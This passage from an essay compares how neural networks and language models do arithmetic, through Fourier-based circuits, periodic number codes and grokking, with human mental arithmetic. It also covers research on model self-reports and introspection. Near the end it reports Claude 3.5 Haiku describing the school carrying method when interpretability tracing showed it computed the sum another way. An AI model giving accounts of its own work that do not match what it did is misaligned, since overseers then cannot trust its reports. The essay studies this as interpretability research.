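According to the post, the Fourier basis is essentially the only one that simplifies every convolution in this way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* gives a short argument. Convolving with δ₁ shifts a function by one place. Suppose the shift only multiplies a function f by a constant ω, so that f(x + 1) = ω·f(x). Since 113 steps lead back to the start, ω¹¹³ must equal 1. The only solutions are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in 113 steps.

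None of these waves is better than the others. Multiplying every number by 5 modulo 113 keeps all correct sums correct but rearranges the frequencies. This is probably why Nanda and colleagues found different frequencies in each run.

Sines and cosines are convenient for the task, but a network could instead memorise every sum. Something in training has to favour the periodic solution.

### What margin maximisation proves

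Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, identify one such preference, for networks with a large margin. The margin on a question is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any question. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would increase the margin without improving the method, so the researchers fix the total size of the weights and look for the network with the largest margin.

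A penalty on large weights can push training towards a large margin. Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the margin of the network that minimises the training objective approaches the maximum. *Where Do Features Come From?* (Edelman, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) explains the result for a general audience.

The proof concerns networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. A neuron with weights u, v and w adds (uₐ + v_b)² · w_c to the score of candidate c. If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for p = 113), every network with the largest margin has two properties:

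- Each neuron's weights u, v and w are pure cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phase of w is the sum of the phases of u and v.
- Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

The reason for the single frequency is fairly simple. Let U_k, V_k and W_k be the strengths of frequency k in a neuron's three sets of weights. If the phases line up, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer's lead is proportional to

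U₁V₁W₁ + U₂V₂W₂ + U₃V₃W₃ + …

The limit on weight size applies to the sum of the squared strengths, so a neuron that divides its weight equally between two frequencies reduces each strength by a factor of √2 and each product by a factor of 2.83. The two products add up to only 71% of what one frequency would give, and dividing the weight among all 56 frequencies would leave 13%. Each neuron therefore contributes most when it uses a single frequency, and different neurons have to use different frequencies to separate the right answer from wrong answers that score nearly as high.

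The same network can also fit every sum with weights that have no simple Fourier pattern. Morwani and colleagues construct such a solution and show that its margin is smaller. When they trained networks on addition modulo 71, the margin approached the predicted maximum and nearly every neuron ended up with a single frequency.

The theorem covers only networks that train on every pair, and it measures weight size by adding up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay uses squares. It predicts that all 56 frequencies appear when p = 113, but Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five. A similar theorem for permutations of five cards predicts that every nontrivial irreducible representation appears, but Chughtai and colleagues never saw the largest in 50 runs. The preference for one frequency or representation per neuron fits the experiments much better than the prediction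 that a network uses them all.

The exact shape of the waves also depends on the network. With ReLU neurons and ordinary weight decay, Morwani and colleagues found about 90% of a neuron's Fourier power at one frequency instead of nearly all of it. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, looked more closely at ReLU networks trained modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value. To see why, Swaroop built networks by hand with 64 neurons and cosine output weights:

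| Input weights | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with squaring |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine waves | 36.5% | 95.6% |
| Square waves | 44.5% | 80.2% |

Networks learn periodic weights with both ReLU and squaring activations. Square waves work better with ReLU and cosines work better with squaring, so training may find the waveform that suits the activation function.

### How gradient descent selects a frequency

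Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the margin theorem describes the best solution but not when its structure forms. Other work tracks the weights during training.

He et al. found that frequencies compete within each neuron. A neuron's random initial weights contain every frequency in small amounts. All of them grow during training, but those that start stronger and with better-aligned phases grow faster, until one dominates. The researchers compare the starting values to lottery tickets. Their proof assumes small initial weights and neurons that square their input.

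Their analysis begins by breaking the weights into Fourier waves, so it takes for granted that waves are the right thing to look at. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives the waves from the training data. If a = 3, the answer is always three places further round than b, so the table that relates b to the answer is a shift by three places. The tables for the other values of a are shifts too, and all shifts have the same Fourier waves as their natural patterns. Early in training, these tables determine the main part of each weight's change. For each frequency, the result is approximately

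rate of change of U = C·V·W − λ·U,

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. V and W follow the same kind of equation. The growth term is the slope of the product UVW from the margin proof, so the first steps of training already increase the quantity that the largest-margin network maximises.

The equation also shows why small initial differences matter so much. Suppose that two frequencies each have three equal, aligned strengths, one frequency starts twice as strong as the other, and there is no weight decay. In this approximation, the weaker frequency only doubles in the time the stronger one takes to grow without limit. With weight decay, a frequency whose strengths start below λ/C shrinks to nothing.

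Experiments in the same paper show how much the strength of weight decay matters. In the training data, 10% of the answers were random. Without weight decay, the network memorised everything, including the wrong answers, and got no new sums right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it memorised the wrong answers but got nearly all the new sums right. At 0.0005 it ignored the wrong answers and still generalised well, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

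The periodic structure can form well before it affects the network's answers. Swaroop trained networks on data with 30% wrong labels, and the networks got only 0.4% of new sums right. Replacing each neuron's weights with ideal waves of the same main frequency and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%. In experiments modulo 31, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found that the training loss varied by less than 8% over a stretch of 7,500 updates. During that stretch, in all 20 runs, accuracy on new sums rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of neuron activity that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual optimiser whose steps stay the same length however small the gradient is, so their result does not show that ordinary training can make as much progress at nearly constant loss.

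### Changing the learning rule

If the task determines the algorithm, different ways of training should lead to the same one. Sager and colleagues tested this by training networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each to add modulo 31. They varied the learning rule, that is, how the network calculates each neuron's error signal and how the optimiser turns that signal into weight changes.

Every rule that led to grokking produced the usual Fourier computation, but the number of neurons involved varied widely. With backpropagation and Adam, the most common combination, the first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons. Giving every neuron an error signal of the same size raised this to about 254 and lowered accuracy on new sums from 99.8% to 97.6%. A neuron remained in use if its error signal was large enough relative to weight decay, much as a frequency has to outgrow weight decay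 in the equation above.

Because its circuit was smaller, the concentrated network could lose 62% of its neurons, starting with the weakest, before accuracy dropped below 90%, compared with 20% for the spread-out network. It also learned subtraction in 640 epochs, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out network and 1,410 for one trained from scratch. Its unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of this advantage. The spread-out network was more robust to the random removal of neurons.

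Some learning rules produced no general method. Networks trained with feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random weights, learned the training sums, but their accuracy on new sums was still near zero after 15,000 epochs. The learning rule can determine whether a network generalises and how many neurons it uses. Among the networks that did generalise, the rule did not change the basic method, although the researchers checked this only for modular addition.

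### Peaks that come from the text

General text contains few modular sums, so the convolution argument does not explain why language models develop periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues found peaks at these periods in transformers, LSTMs and plain counts of numbers, and the same peaks appear in older word vectors such as GloVe. The peaks presumably arise because people favour round numbers.

One experiment tested how little a model needs by replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number. A transformer trained on this text had almost the same peaks, but a probe could no longer read any remainders from its embeddings. A probe had also failed to read remainders from the LSTM's embeddings, even when the LSTM was trained on the original text.

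The theorem that explains such failures compares two kinds of variation. If we group the numbers from 0 to 999 by last digit and average the embeddings in each group, the Fourier power at period 10 and its fractions (5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2) measures how far apart the ten averages are. Some power at these periods is necessary for a probe trained in the usual way to learn anything, because without it the averages coincide.

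It is not sufficient, because the numbers within a group may be so spread out that the groups overlap. The overlap is severe in the construction that gave 17, 26 and 35 the same value. For numbers below 1,000, this construction adds the last digit to the number formed by the digits before it, so 347 gets 7 + 34 = 41. This produces only 109 different values. Numbers with the same last digit never share a value, so a probe that predicts the last digit from the value can be right about at most one number per value. Its accuracy is therefore at most 109 out of 1,000, or 10.9%, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing.

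The LSTM has the same problem. Its group averages are further apart than the transformer's, but the numbers within each group vary so much in the same directions that its best ratio of separation to spread is about a hundredth of the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues criticize inferences from Fourier peaks, including those of Nanda and colleagues. The criticism is fair for language models but does little to weaken the work on modular addition. Nanda and colleagues also used ablations and checked the output weights, and the theorem covers only periods that divide the total count of numbers evenly, so it does not apply when that count is a prime such as 113. The criticism applies more to studies that find peaks in a model's embeddings and assume the model can use them.

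### What makes the remainders readable

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text in other ways to find out where the readable remainders come from. Each transformer had about 300 million parameters and trained on about 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The peaks stayed in every case, but the probe's scores for the last digit varied (0 is chance and 100 is perfect):

| Change to training | Last-digit score |
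|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Context cut from 1,024 tokens to 64 | 72 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 41 |
| Number sequences moved to unrelated text | 29 |
| Numbers drawn at random | Chance |

A number's neighbours evidently carry a lot of information about its last digit. With a context of two tokens, the model predicts each token from only the one before it, yet the probe still scored 41. The surrounding words seem to matter more than the other numbers, since moving number sequences to unrelated text did more damage than keeping numbers apart. The experiments don't show which words or phrases provide the information.

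The architecture matters too. Two newer recurrent architectures, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80, close to the transformer. The LSTM failed with both 4 and 12 layers, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, raised its last-digit score to 39. The optimiser had a smaller effect, which depended on the architecture. Changing from AdamW to Muon, a newer optimiser, raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered Mamba-2's from 80 to 77.

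These probes read only the embeddings, so later layers of an LSTM might still compute the last digit. Some evidence suggests that readable embeddings help with arithmetic. When the researchers trained two of the transformers further on long additions, the one first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the second model had never been trained on numbers used sensibly, which could have slowed its learning in other ways.

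### Which words appear together

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how text can produce periodic codes. The account starts from how often pairs of words appear near each other. For two months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and April appear together about as often as August and September. In a table of these frequencies for all twelve months, each row is therefore roughly the row above it shifted by one place. The natural patterns of such a table are Fourier waves, as with modular addition, but here the regularity comes from the text instead of the task.

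The researchers proved that simple word-embedding models use these waves as the coordinates of their vectors. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the months form a circle in the two main directions. Years don't repeat in a cycle, so the theory predicts, correctly, that they form an open curve with ripples. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but their representations match the predicted shapes well.

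The circle does not depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month entries from a table of word co-occurrences in Wikipedia, and the months (excluding May, because the word has another meaning) still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that last digits remained partly readable when no two numbers could interact.

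The theory does not yet explain periods 2, 5 and 10. If the link between two numbers only weakened as the gap between them grew, waves with long periods would dominate and period 10 would not stand out. A peak at period 10 would require numbers 10 apart to appear in more similar contexts than numbers 9 or 11 apart. That is plausible for numbers written in decimal, but Karkada and colleagues' experiments concentrate on time and place.

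### Tokens and number bases

Models can also acquire these codes from arithmetic alone, but whether they do depends on how the tokeniser splits numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, using tokens of up to three digits. With both optimisers, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number and answer fitted in a single token, the frequencies varied from run to run and the probes performed near chance.

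Periodic codes arise because adding long numbers involves modular addition when each token holds three digits. In 700,800 + 100,500 = 801,300, the last token of the answer is 800 + 500 mod 1000, or 300, and the extra thousand carries over to the token before it. Every token of the answer is the sum of the matching input tokens and any carry, modulo 1000, which favours periods that divide 1000. Sums that fit in one token don't favour these periods, because they never wrap round.

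The single-token task also had far fewer different sums, about 500,000, which might have caused the difference. A further experiment makes this less likely. The researchers kept the task at six-digit addition and changed only the tokeniser, and the remainders were again readable only when the tokeniser split the numbers.

They also changed the number base. In base 10 the transformer learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes detected no remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute this difference to the Chinese remainder theorem, because 10 is 2 × 5 and 15 is 3 × 5, but 16 is not a product of two smaller numbers without a common factor. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a prime modulus has no smaller factors, yet networks still learn clear circles for it. Those circles also have arbitrary frequencies,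 so the base-16 model may have learned a periodic code that probes for small remainders cannot detect.

Decimal notation does not explain everything that large models learn either. In the 300-million-parameter transformers, probes for remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9 scored near chance, as expected if the periods come from base 10. But in the embeddings of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, probes scored 99 for division by 3, 84 for 7 and 92 for 9.

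## How far these methods differ from human ones

Goodfire grants that representing a number with a group of circles "probably seems like an alien solution", then defends it as ordinary mathematics. Whether that defence works depends on what "alien" means. A method could be alien because

- schools do not teach it,
- people do not think that way,
- human mathematics contains nothing like it, or
- people cannot understand it.

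A method can be alien in one of these ways but not the others. For example, schools may not teach a person's own trick for adding 9, but the trick is still human, mathematical and easy to explain.

### School methods

Most of the methods look strange next to school arithmetic, though parts of them are familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a feature for 6 and 9 that favours sums ending in 5, and children memorise the same fact. The Clock algorithm is, in Zhong and colleagues' words, "familiar to anyone who has learned to read a clock", but children do not learn to use five 113-hour clocks at once, on which adding 1 moves the hand 14 or 35 places. People also routinely multiplied by adding logarithms when they used slide rules and printed tables, although those logarithms were not discrete.

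This is a weak test of alienness, because people also calculate in ways that differ from the written method.

### Two-digit sums without paper

Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, tested 48 students, about half of whom were very anxious about mathematics. Each student solved 48 sums of two two-digit numbers without paper and explained after each one how they had done it. The experimenter sorted the explanations into 13 categories. For 36 + 59, four of them would be:

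- adding units and tens separately: (6 + 9) + (30 + 50)
- rounding one number up: (36 + 60) − 1
- picturing the sum written in columns
- recalling the complete answer

The students added units and tens separately in 56% of the sums. When the units produced no carry, the more anxious and less anxious groups both did so 74% of the time. With a carry, the share fell to 27% in the more anxious group and 50% in the less anxious one, and rounding became more common. The more anxious students pictured the written columns in 16% of all sums, and the less anxious students did so in 6%. Almost nobody recalled a complete answer.

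People therefore rarely add in their heads by imagining the written column layout. But most of these students did add units and tens separately, at least for easier sums. The sample was small and left out people with moderate anxiety, so the percentages may not hold for adults in general.

People do not always start with the units either. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (Goettfried and Zamarian, 2025) reviews an eye-tracking experiment in which adults solved sums such as 519 + 461 starting with either the units or the hundreds. Starting with the hundreds was usually faster, but people were more likely to start with the units when a sum had more carries.

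### Recalling or counting small sums

A person who adds 6 and 9 separately still has to recall or work out that the sum is 15. Adults often say they just know such answers. In *Give or Take*, adults reported recalling the answer to 63% of additions, counting for 24%, and transforming the problem for 10%.

The same person may use different methods at different times. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people checked sums such as 7 + 4 = 12. Some counted up from 7 and others recalled the answer, but fewer reported counting when they were also doing a second task. Counting makes heavy demands on working memory. As *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* explains, someone who counts to find 9 + 4 has to remember the 9, step through 10, 11, 12 and 13, and track how many steps they have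 taken.

Psychologists disagree about whether adults recall the answers to the smallest sums. The usual view is that childhood practice stores these answers in long-term memory. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the alternative that adults add numbers from 1 to 4 by counting too quickly to notice.

The main evidence is timing. According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues, 2023), ordinary silent counting takes about 125 milliseconds per step. When adding two numbers between 1 and 4, adults take only 20 to 40 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the sum. Some studies found no such increase for other sums up to 10. Chen and Campbell, who favour the view that adults recall the answers, attribute the small increase to interference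 between memorised facts. They attribute its absence for the other sums to sums of exactly 10 being unusually easy. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the increase is still absent when they exclude sums of 10.

Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues scanned the brains of 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults, while they did sums up to 10. In the youngest group, many of whom probably still counted, larger sums produced more activity in part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. The same region became more sensitive to the size of the sum with age, but only when both numbers were 4 or less. If people switched to recall as they grew up, other regions should take over. The finding fits the theory of fast counting, although a scan shows where activity changes, not the steps of a calculation.

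Researchers can inspect the weights of a network that adds modulo 113, but they still disagree about how adults work out 2 + 3.

### How well people report their methods

Much of the evidence about mental arithmetic depends on people's own reports of what they did. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment that shows how such reports can go wrong. Once a week for eight weeks, Siegler and Stern gave German second graders problems of the form A + B − B, such as 18 + 5 − 5. The shortcut is to answer A without calculating. The researchers timed each answer and asked the child how they had found it.

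Children often answered within four seconds, too quickly to have added and subtracted, but said that they had calculated. Almost 90% used the shortcut before they first reported it. Their times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before their first unreported shortcut to less than three seconds when they used it. *Unconscious Insights* adds that 80% reported the shortcut within five problems of first using it, so they probably had the words to describe it all along.

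People's reports of their own methods are often more accurate than this. Siegler notes that even five-year-olds can give valid accounts of how they solved a problem immediately afterwards. In *Oscillatory EEG Correlates of Arithmetic Strategies*, Grabner and De Smedt recorded electrical brain activity while people did sums. The recordings differed between problems whose answers people said they had recalled and those they said they had worked out, even when the problems were of similar size.

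Asking people to report their method could also change it. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found that thinking aloud did not affect performance on average but having to explain one's thinking improved it.

These findings support using people's reports to distinguish recall from slower, step-by-step calculation. Such reports are less helpful for a process too fast to notice, such as the rapid counting that Thevenot and Barrouillet propose. People also cannot report how their neurons represent a number.

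### Rough sizes and exact digits

Haiku combines a rough size with an exact last digit, and people do something partly similar. *Categorical and continuous* describes evidence that people process the tens and units of a two-digit number separately and then combine them. This is closer to the separate digit circuits in Llama 3 8B than to Haiku's method, in which the rough estimate covers the whole sum.

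People also have an approximate number sense, which lets them judge quantities without counting. Goettfried and Zamarian describe an experiment in which people solved problems such as 53 + 16 and then looked for the answer on a line from 0 to 100. Their first glance and later eye movements erred in different directions, which the researchers interpreted as a rough estimate followed by a correction. But the participants had already said the answer aloud, so they may have used the estimate to locate the answer on the line rather than to calculate it.

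In another experiment in the review, people checked sums such as 18 + 27, and their eye movements suggested that they first added the units exactly to see whether there was a carry. Haiku's method does not need that step.

People often calculate even when they want only an approximate answer. In *Solving Math Problems Approximately*, adults reported using approximate calculation in 70% of trials and a sense of magnitude in 25%, while fourth graders relied on a sense of magnitude in 62%. Haiku's features for numbers "near 36" and "near 60" do not clearly correspond to either strategy.

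### Waves and simultaneous partial answers

None of this research describes people adding waves. Ashkenazi and Najjar's categories include several kinds of rounding and splitting, but not rotation or remainders after division by 5. Their students averaged between 5 and 11 seconds, depending on the group and whether the units produced a carry. Llama-3.1-8B works on several remainders at once and does much of the calculation in a single layer.

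Goodfire suspects that no reader uses Llama's decimal method to get from August to February. A person could also number the months, but would probably not use a code based on tens for weekdays, which repeat every seven days.

However, the comparison is uneven, because the studies of people mostly describe steps that take long enough to notice or time, while the studies of networks describe the representations behind each step. Someone who says "6 and 9 make 15" has not explained how their brain produced the 15. That process may also involve several partial answers at once. In Campbell's theory of recall, which Thevenot and Barrouillet dispute, related facts interfere with one another while a person retrieves an answer.

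The rotation methods are therefore unlike anything people report. Whether they are unlike what human neurons do during addition is still unknown.

### The influence of decimal writing

The periods that language models use to represent numbers come from the human convention of writing numbers in decimal. Kantamneni and Tegmark call periods 2, 5 and 10 "initially surprising" but sensible for that reason, and add that it is often useful to know whether a number is even.

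Decimal notation affects people too. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, asked 21 students to add lists of single digits in their heads and measured how long they took to add each digit to the running total.

| Type of addition | Example | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from a round number | 10 + 5 | 638 ms |
| Stays below the next round number | 15 + 4 | 935 ms |
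| Reaches a round number exactly | 15 + 5 | 823 ms |
| Passes a round number | 15 + 6 | 1,298 ms |

Larger sums usually take longer, but the students reached a round number faster than smaller totals just below it. In a second experiment, they saw two digits at a time, and their times suggest that they often changed the order in which they added the digits to make a round number first.

Neth and Payne also cite evidence that language and training affect how people do arithmetic. The Basque word for 35 means "twenty and fifteen", and Basque speakers solve 20 + 15 faster than 25 + 10. Expert abacus users take longer when a calculation needs more bead movements, and their errors look like the result of misplacing beads on an imagined abacus. People can therefore learn very different representations of the same numbers.

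Decimal notation affects models and people differently. Passing a ten slowed the students down, but a carry did not make GPT-J more likely to give an answer 10 too low.

### Standard mathematics in a new arrangement

Goodfire defends the circles mainly on the grounds that breaking a pattern into waves is Fourier decomposition, a common mathematical technique. It also compares Llama's remainder code to a residue number system, an established way of representing numbers, although such systems normally use divisors that share no factor. Fourier waves are the natural choice for modular addition because of the convolution argument. The accounts of permutation networks also use standard ideas, such as cosets and irreducible representations.

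The Pizza algorithm is the best candidate for a new method, because Zhong and colleagues found no earlier description of it. But it uses familiar concepts such as midpoints, angles and absolute values, and a mathematician who had never seen it could check it in a few lines.

This counts strongly against the claim that the networks have discovered a kind of mathematics that people lack. It does not make the methods human in every respect, since mathematicians also write down procedures that nobody would use in their head.

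### Grid cells

The brain also has a periodic code, which it uses for location. Grid cells are neurons that become active at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance* explains that one grid cell cannot identify a place because its activity repeats, but cells with different spacings can identify it together. Cells that share a spacing form a module. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* compares the modules to a residue number system and applies the Chinese remainder theorem to them.

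The grid-cell code resembles a language model's number circles, but the two use their periods differently. *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs* describes a simplified model of positions along a line, in which a module with period λ has λ cells. The combined pattern repeats only after the least common multiple of the periods. In this model, three modules with periods 9, 10 and 11 would have 30 cells in total and distinguish 990 positions. Modules with the helix's periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, would have 117 cells but distinguish only 100 positions, because the three smaller periods all divide 100.

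The small circles therefore add no range to the code, although they seem to make it more precise. Extra circles add no range in the small modular networks either.

The periods also have different explanations. *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells* examines how the periods of successive grid cell modules should be related if the brain represents location with as few cells as possible. The periods in language models instead follow decimal notation.

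The geometry also differs. *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* describes grid cells that fire at the corners of equilateral triangles covering a surface, so each module represents a position in two dimensions, while a number circle represents a position in only one.

Grid cells show that brains can use periodic codes, but the research on them concerns how the brain represents places. It gives no reason to think that people use grid cells to add 36 and 59, or that they add with a Clock algorithm.

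### Which methods are alien

People can follow every procedure researchers have worked out so far. Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm "less intuitive, but comprehensible". Some of their other networks seemed to use even more complex methods, but McCracken and colleagues later found ordinary waves in those too.

The table compares the main cases with each meaning of "alien". "Mental methods" means those that people report or that experiments have identified.

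| Method | Unlike school methods | Unlike known mental methods | Unlike human mathematics | Impossible to understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Pizza | Yes | Yes | Only in its arrangement | No |
| Permutation circuits | Yes | No clear comparison | No | No, but only partly explained |
| Number helix | Yes | Yes | No | No, but only partly explained |
| Rough size and last digit | Partly | Partly | No | No, but only partly explained |
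| Months as decimal sums | Partly | Partly | No | No, but only partly explained |
| Fitting a word on a line | Partly | Partly | No | No, but only partly explained |

The last two columns could be too reassuring, because researchers look for structure with tools from human mathematics. A Fourier transform is good at finding waves but may miss other kinds of order. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves and straight lines to GPT-J's neurons, but these did not account for all of the model's performance. The unexplained part may be noise, more of the same waves or something less familiar. So far, there is no evidence that it is beyond human understanding.

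## What correct answers and self-explanations leave hidden

Researchers discovered all of these methods by looking inside the networks. Correct answers gave no sign of them, and when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described a different method. These cases suggest a general argument:

1. Different algorithms can produce the same outputs.
2. Training changes a network's weights to improve its outputs, whether or not its steps resemble a person's.
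3. Human-like output is therefore weak evidence of human-like computation.

### Testing the argument

Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible questions, and a network that uses the Clock and one that uses the Pizza can both get all of them right. When both do, no test of their answers can tell them apart. Comparing the scores they give each possible answer may not help either, because companion circles can make a network that averages two points produce the Clock's scores. Psychologists often time people's answers to work out their methods, but this doesn't work for a transformer, because it sends every question through the same layers.

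How much a set of answers reveals depends on how well each possible method predicts them. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a human-like method, given the answers = odds beforehand × P(answers | human-like method) / P(answers | other method).

If both methods would give the right answer nearly every time, the fraction is close to 1, so correct answers hardly shift the odds toward either a familiar method or an alien one. The conclusion then depends mostly on the prior odds, which depend on what training tends to produce.

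The claim about training needs some qualification, because language models learn from text that people wrote. This is how decimal notation came to shape the number circles. If a text sets out a calculation step by step, a model has to reproduce the steps to predict the text well. But text rarely shows how a person gets from 6 and 9 to 15, so training on it does little to make a model add the way people do when the steps aren't written out.

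Very different systems can also solve a task through the same steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examined how Claude Opus 4.5 answers (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 without writing down intermediate steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent at successively later layers, in the order a pupil would calculate them, and patching experiments confirmed the order. This sequence is familiar, but it does not show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21, and the model could still compute that step in an unfamiliar way.

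### What errors can show

Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones about which algorithm a network uses. A Pizza network with only one working circle fails on pairs of numbers that sit opposite each other on that circle. Llama-3.1-8B's errors on month calculations that run past December were evidence against it rotating around a circle of twelve.

An error can still have several explanations. *Does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave 59 a probability of 53% and 58 a probability of 46%. The right answer is 56, and any remainder after division by 57 must be less than 57. The post suggests that the model estimated the size of the answer, as Haiku does with sums. A comment on the post describes a similar mistake by Gemma-2-2B, whose most likely answer to 15 mod 7 was 8. But Gemma could also have reached 8 by subtracting 7 once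 instead of twice. Subtracting 57 one time too few would have given GPT-4.1 an answer of 113, so the two models may have gone wrong for different reasons.

Researchers often need an assumption to infer the cause of an error. *The Shape of Addition* treats a digit that is 1 too low as a missed carry and a digit that is 1 too high as an invented one. This is valid only if the model correctly adds the digits in the column before any carry, which the researchers checked separately.

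Looking inside the model can narrow the possibilities. Many language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. A person might guess that they were comparing 11 with 9. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the research lab Transluce investigated the error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of the most active neurons were associated with dates, the 11 September attacks and Bible verses. As a date, 9/11 comes after 9/9, and in the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activity related to dates and verses, the model gave the right answer.

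### Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku, "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?" It answered "95". They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Haiku replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1 ..."

To check whether the longer conversation had made Haiku switch to the school method, the researchers traced how it produced the answer 95 there. They found the same kinds of features as before, including those for the rough size and the last digit. The explanation is a valid way to get 95, and its first step resembles Haiku's memorised fact about 6 and 9, but the researchers found nothing corresponding to carrying the 1 into the tens.

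Anthropic says the mismatch between how Haiku adds and how it explains its sums "may reflect" two kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. It learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers. Neither process requires the explanation to draw on the calculation.

The caution is appropriate because the researchers traced the number 95, not the words "carried the 1", so they did not observe where the explanation came from. The question is also ambiguous, since someone who asks how you got an answer may want a reason to believe it, and the school method provides one. People also misreport their own methods, like the children who used a shortcut but said they had calculated. Still, the exchange shows that a fluent, correct derivation need not describe the calculation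 that preceded it.

### Self-reports in newer models

A model could describe its method correctly without examining it. For example, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may call itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so. The paper therefore counts an accurate report as introspection only if it meets further conditions, such as that the model doesn't simply infer its internal state from its own earlier output.

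Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered part of a model's computation, such as the activity of an attention head, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Matched sham runs left the computation unchanged. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' reports scored 0.5007.

The models contained information about whether their computation had been altered. A probe distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another. A model trained on this task correctly identified all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs in a test with new alterations. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it reported less confidence when its computation had changed. These models apparently had no reliable way to report the internal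 change.

Other results are more favourable. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered a model's activity at one of several positions in a text and asked the model where the change was. The study identified internal components that influence whether the model reports a change and which position it names, which is evidence of a causal link between the internal change and the report.

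The study of newer Claude models helps explain why a model can report some things and not others. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the residual stream that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word at that point or later. They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a small number of these directions can account for. The J-space held only 6% to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, but it had most of the influence on what the model reported.

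In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers replaced the chosen item's representation with another item's. The new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part of the representation, and in 5% when they swapped only the rest.

A second experiment returned to line lengths. The researchers gave the model a passage with lines of about 46 characters and asked it to do one of three things:

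| Task | Normal result | After changing counts in the 40s to the 60s in the J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks the line in the right place | No change |
| State the number of characters | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

When the model only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the J-space, although the model must have used the line length to place the line break. Numbers did appear when a question required the model to report the length or reason about it. The pattern was similar across 11 passages. A model can therefore use a quantity without having it in a reportable form, and can make it reportable when a question requires it.

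This fits Haiku's mistake, although the experiments involved newer models. The J-space consists of things a model might output. There are words for numbers such as 36 and 95, but no common name for a position on a circle of period 10. A model asked about its method might therefore have the numbers and the textbook procedure available, but not the circles. The researchers also found that small numbers were only weakly present in the J-space, and that swapping them there often didn't change the answer. They suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or that their method may miss the relevant representation.

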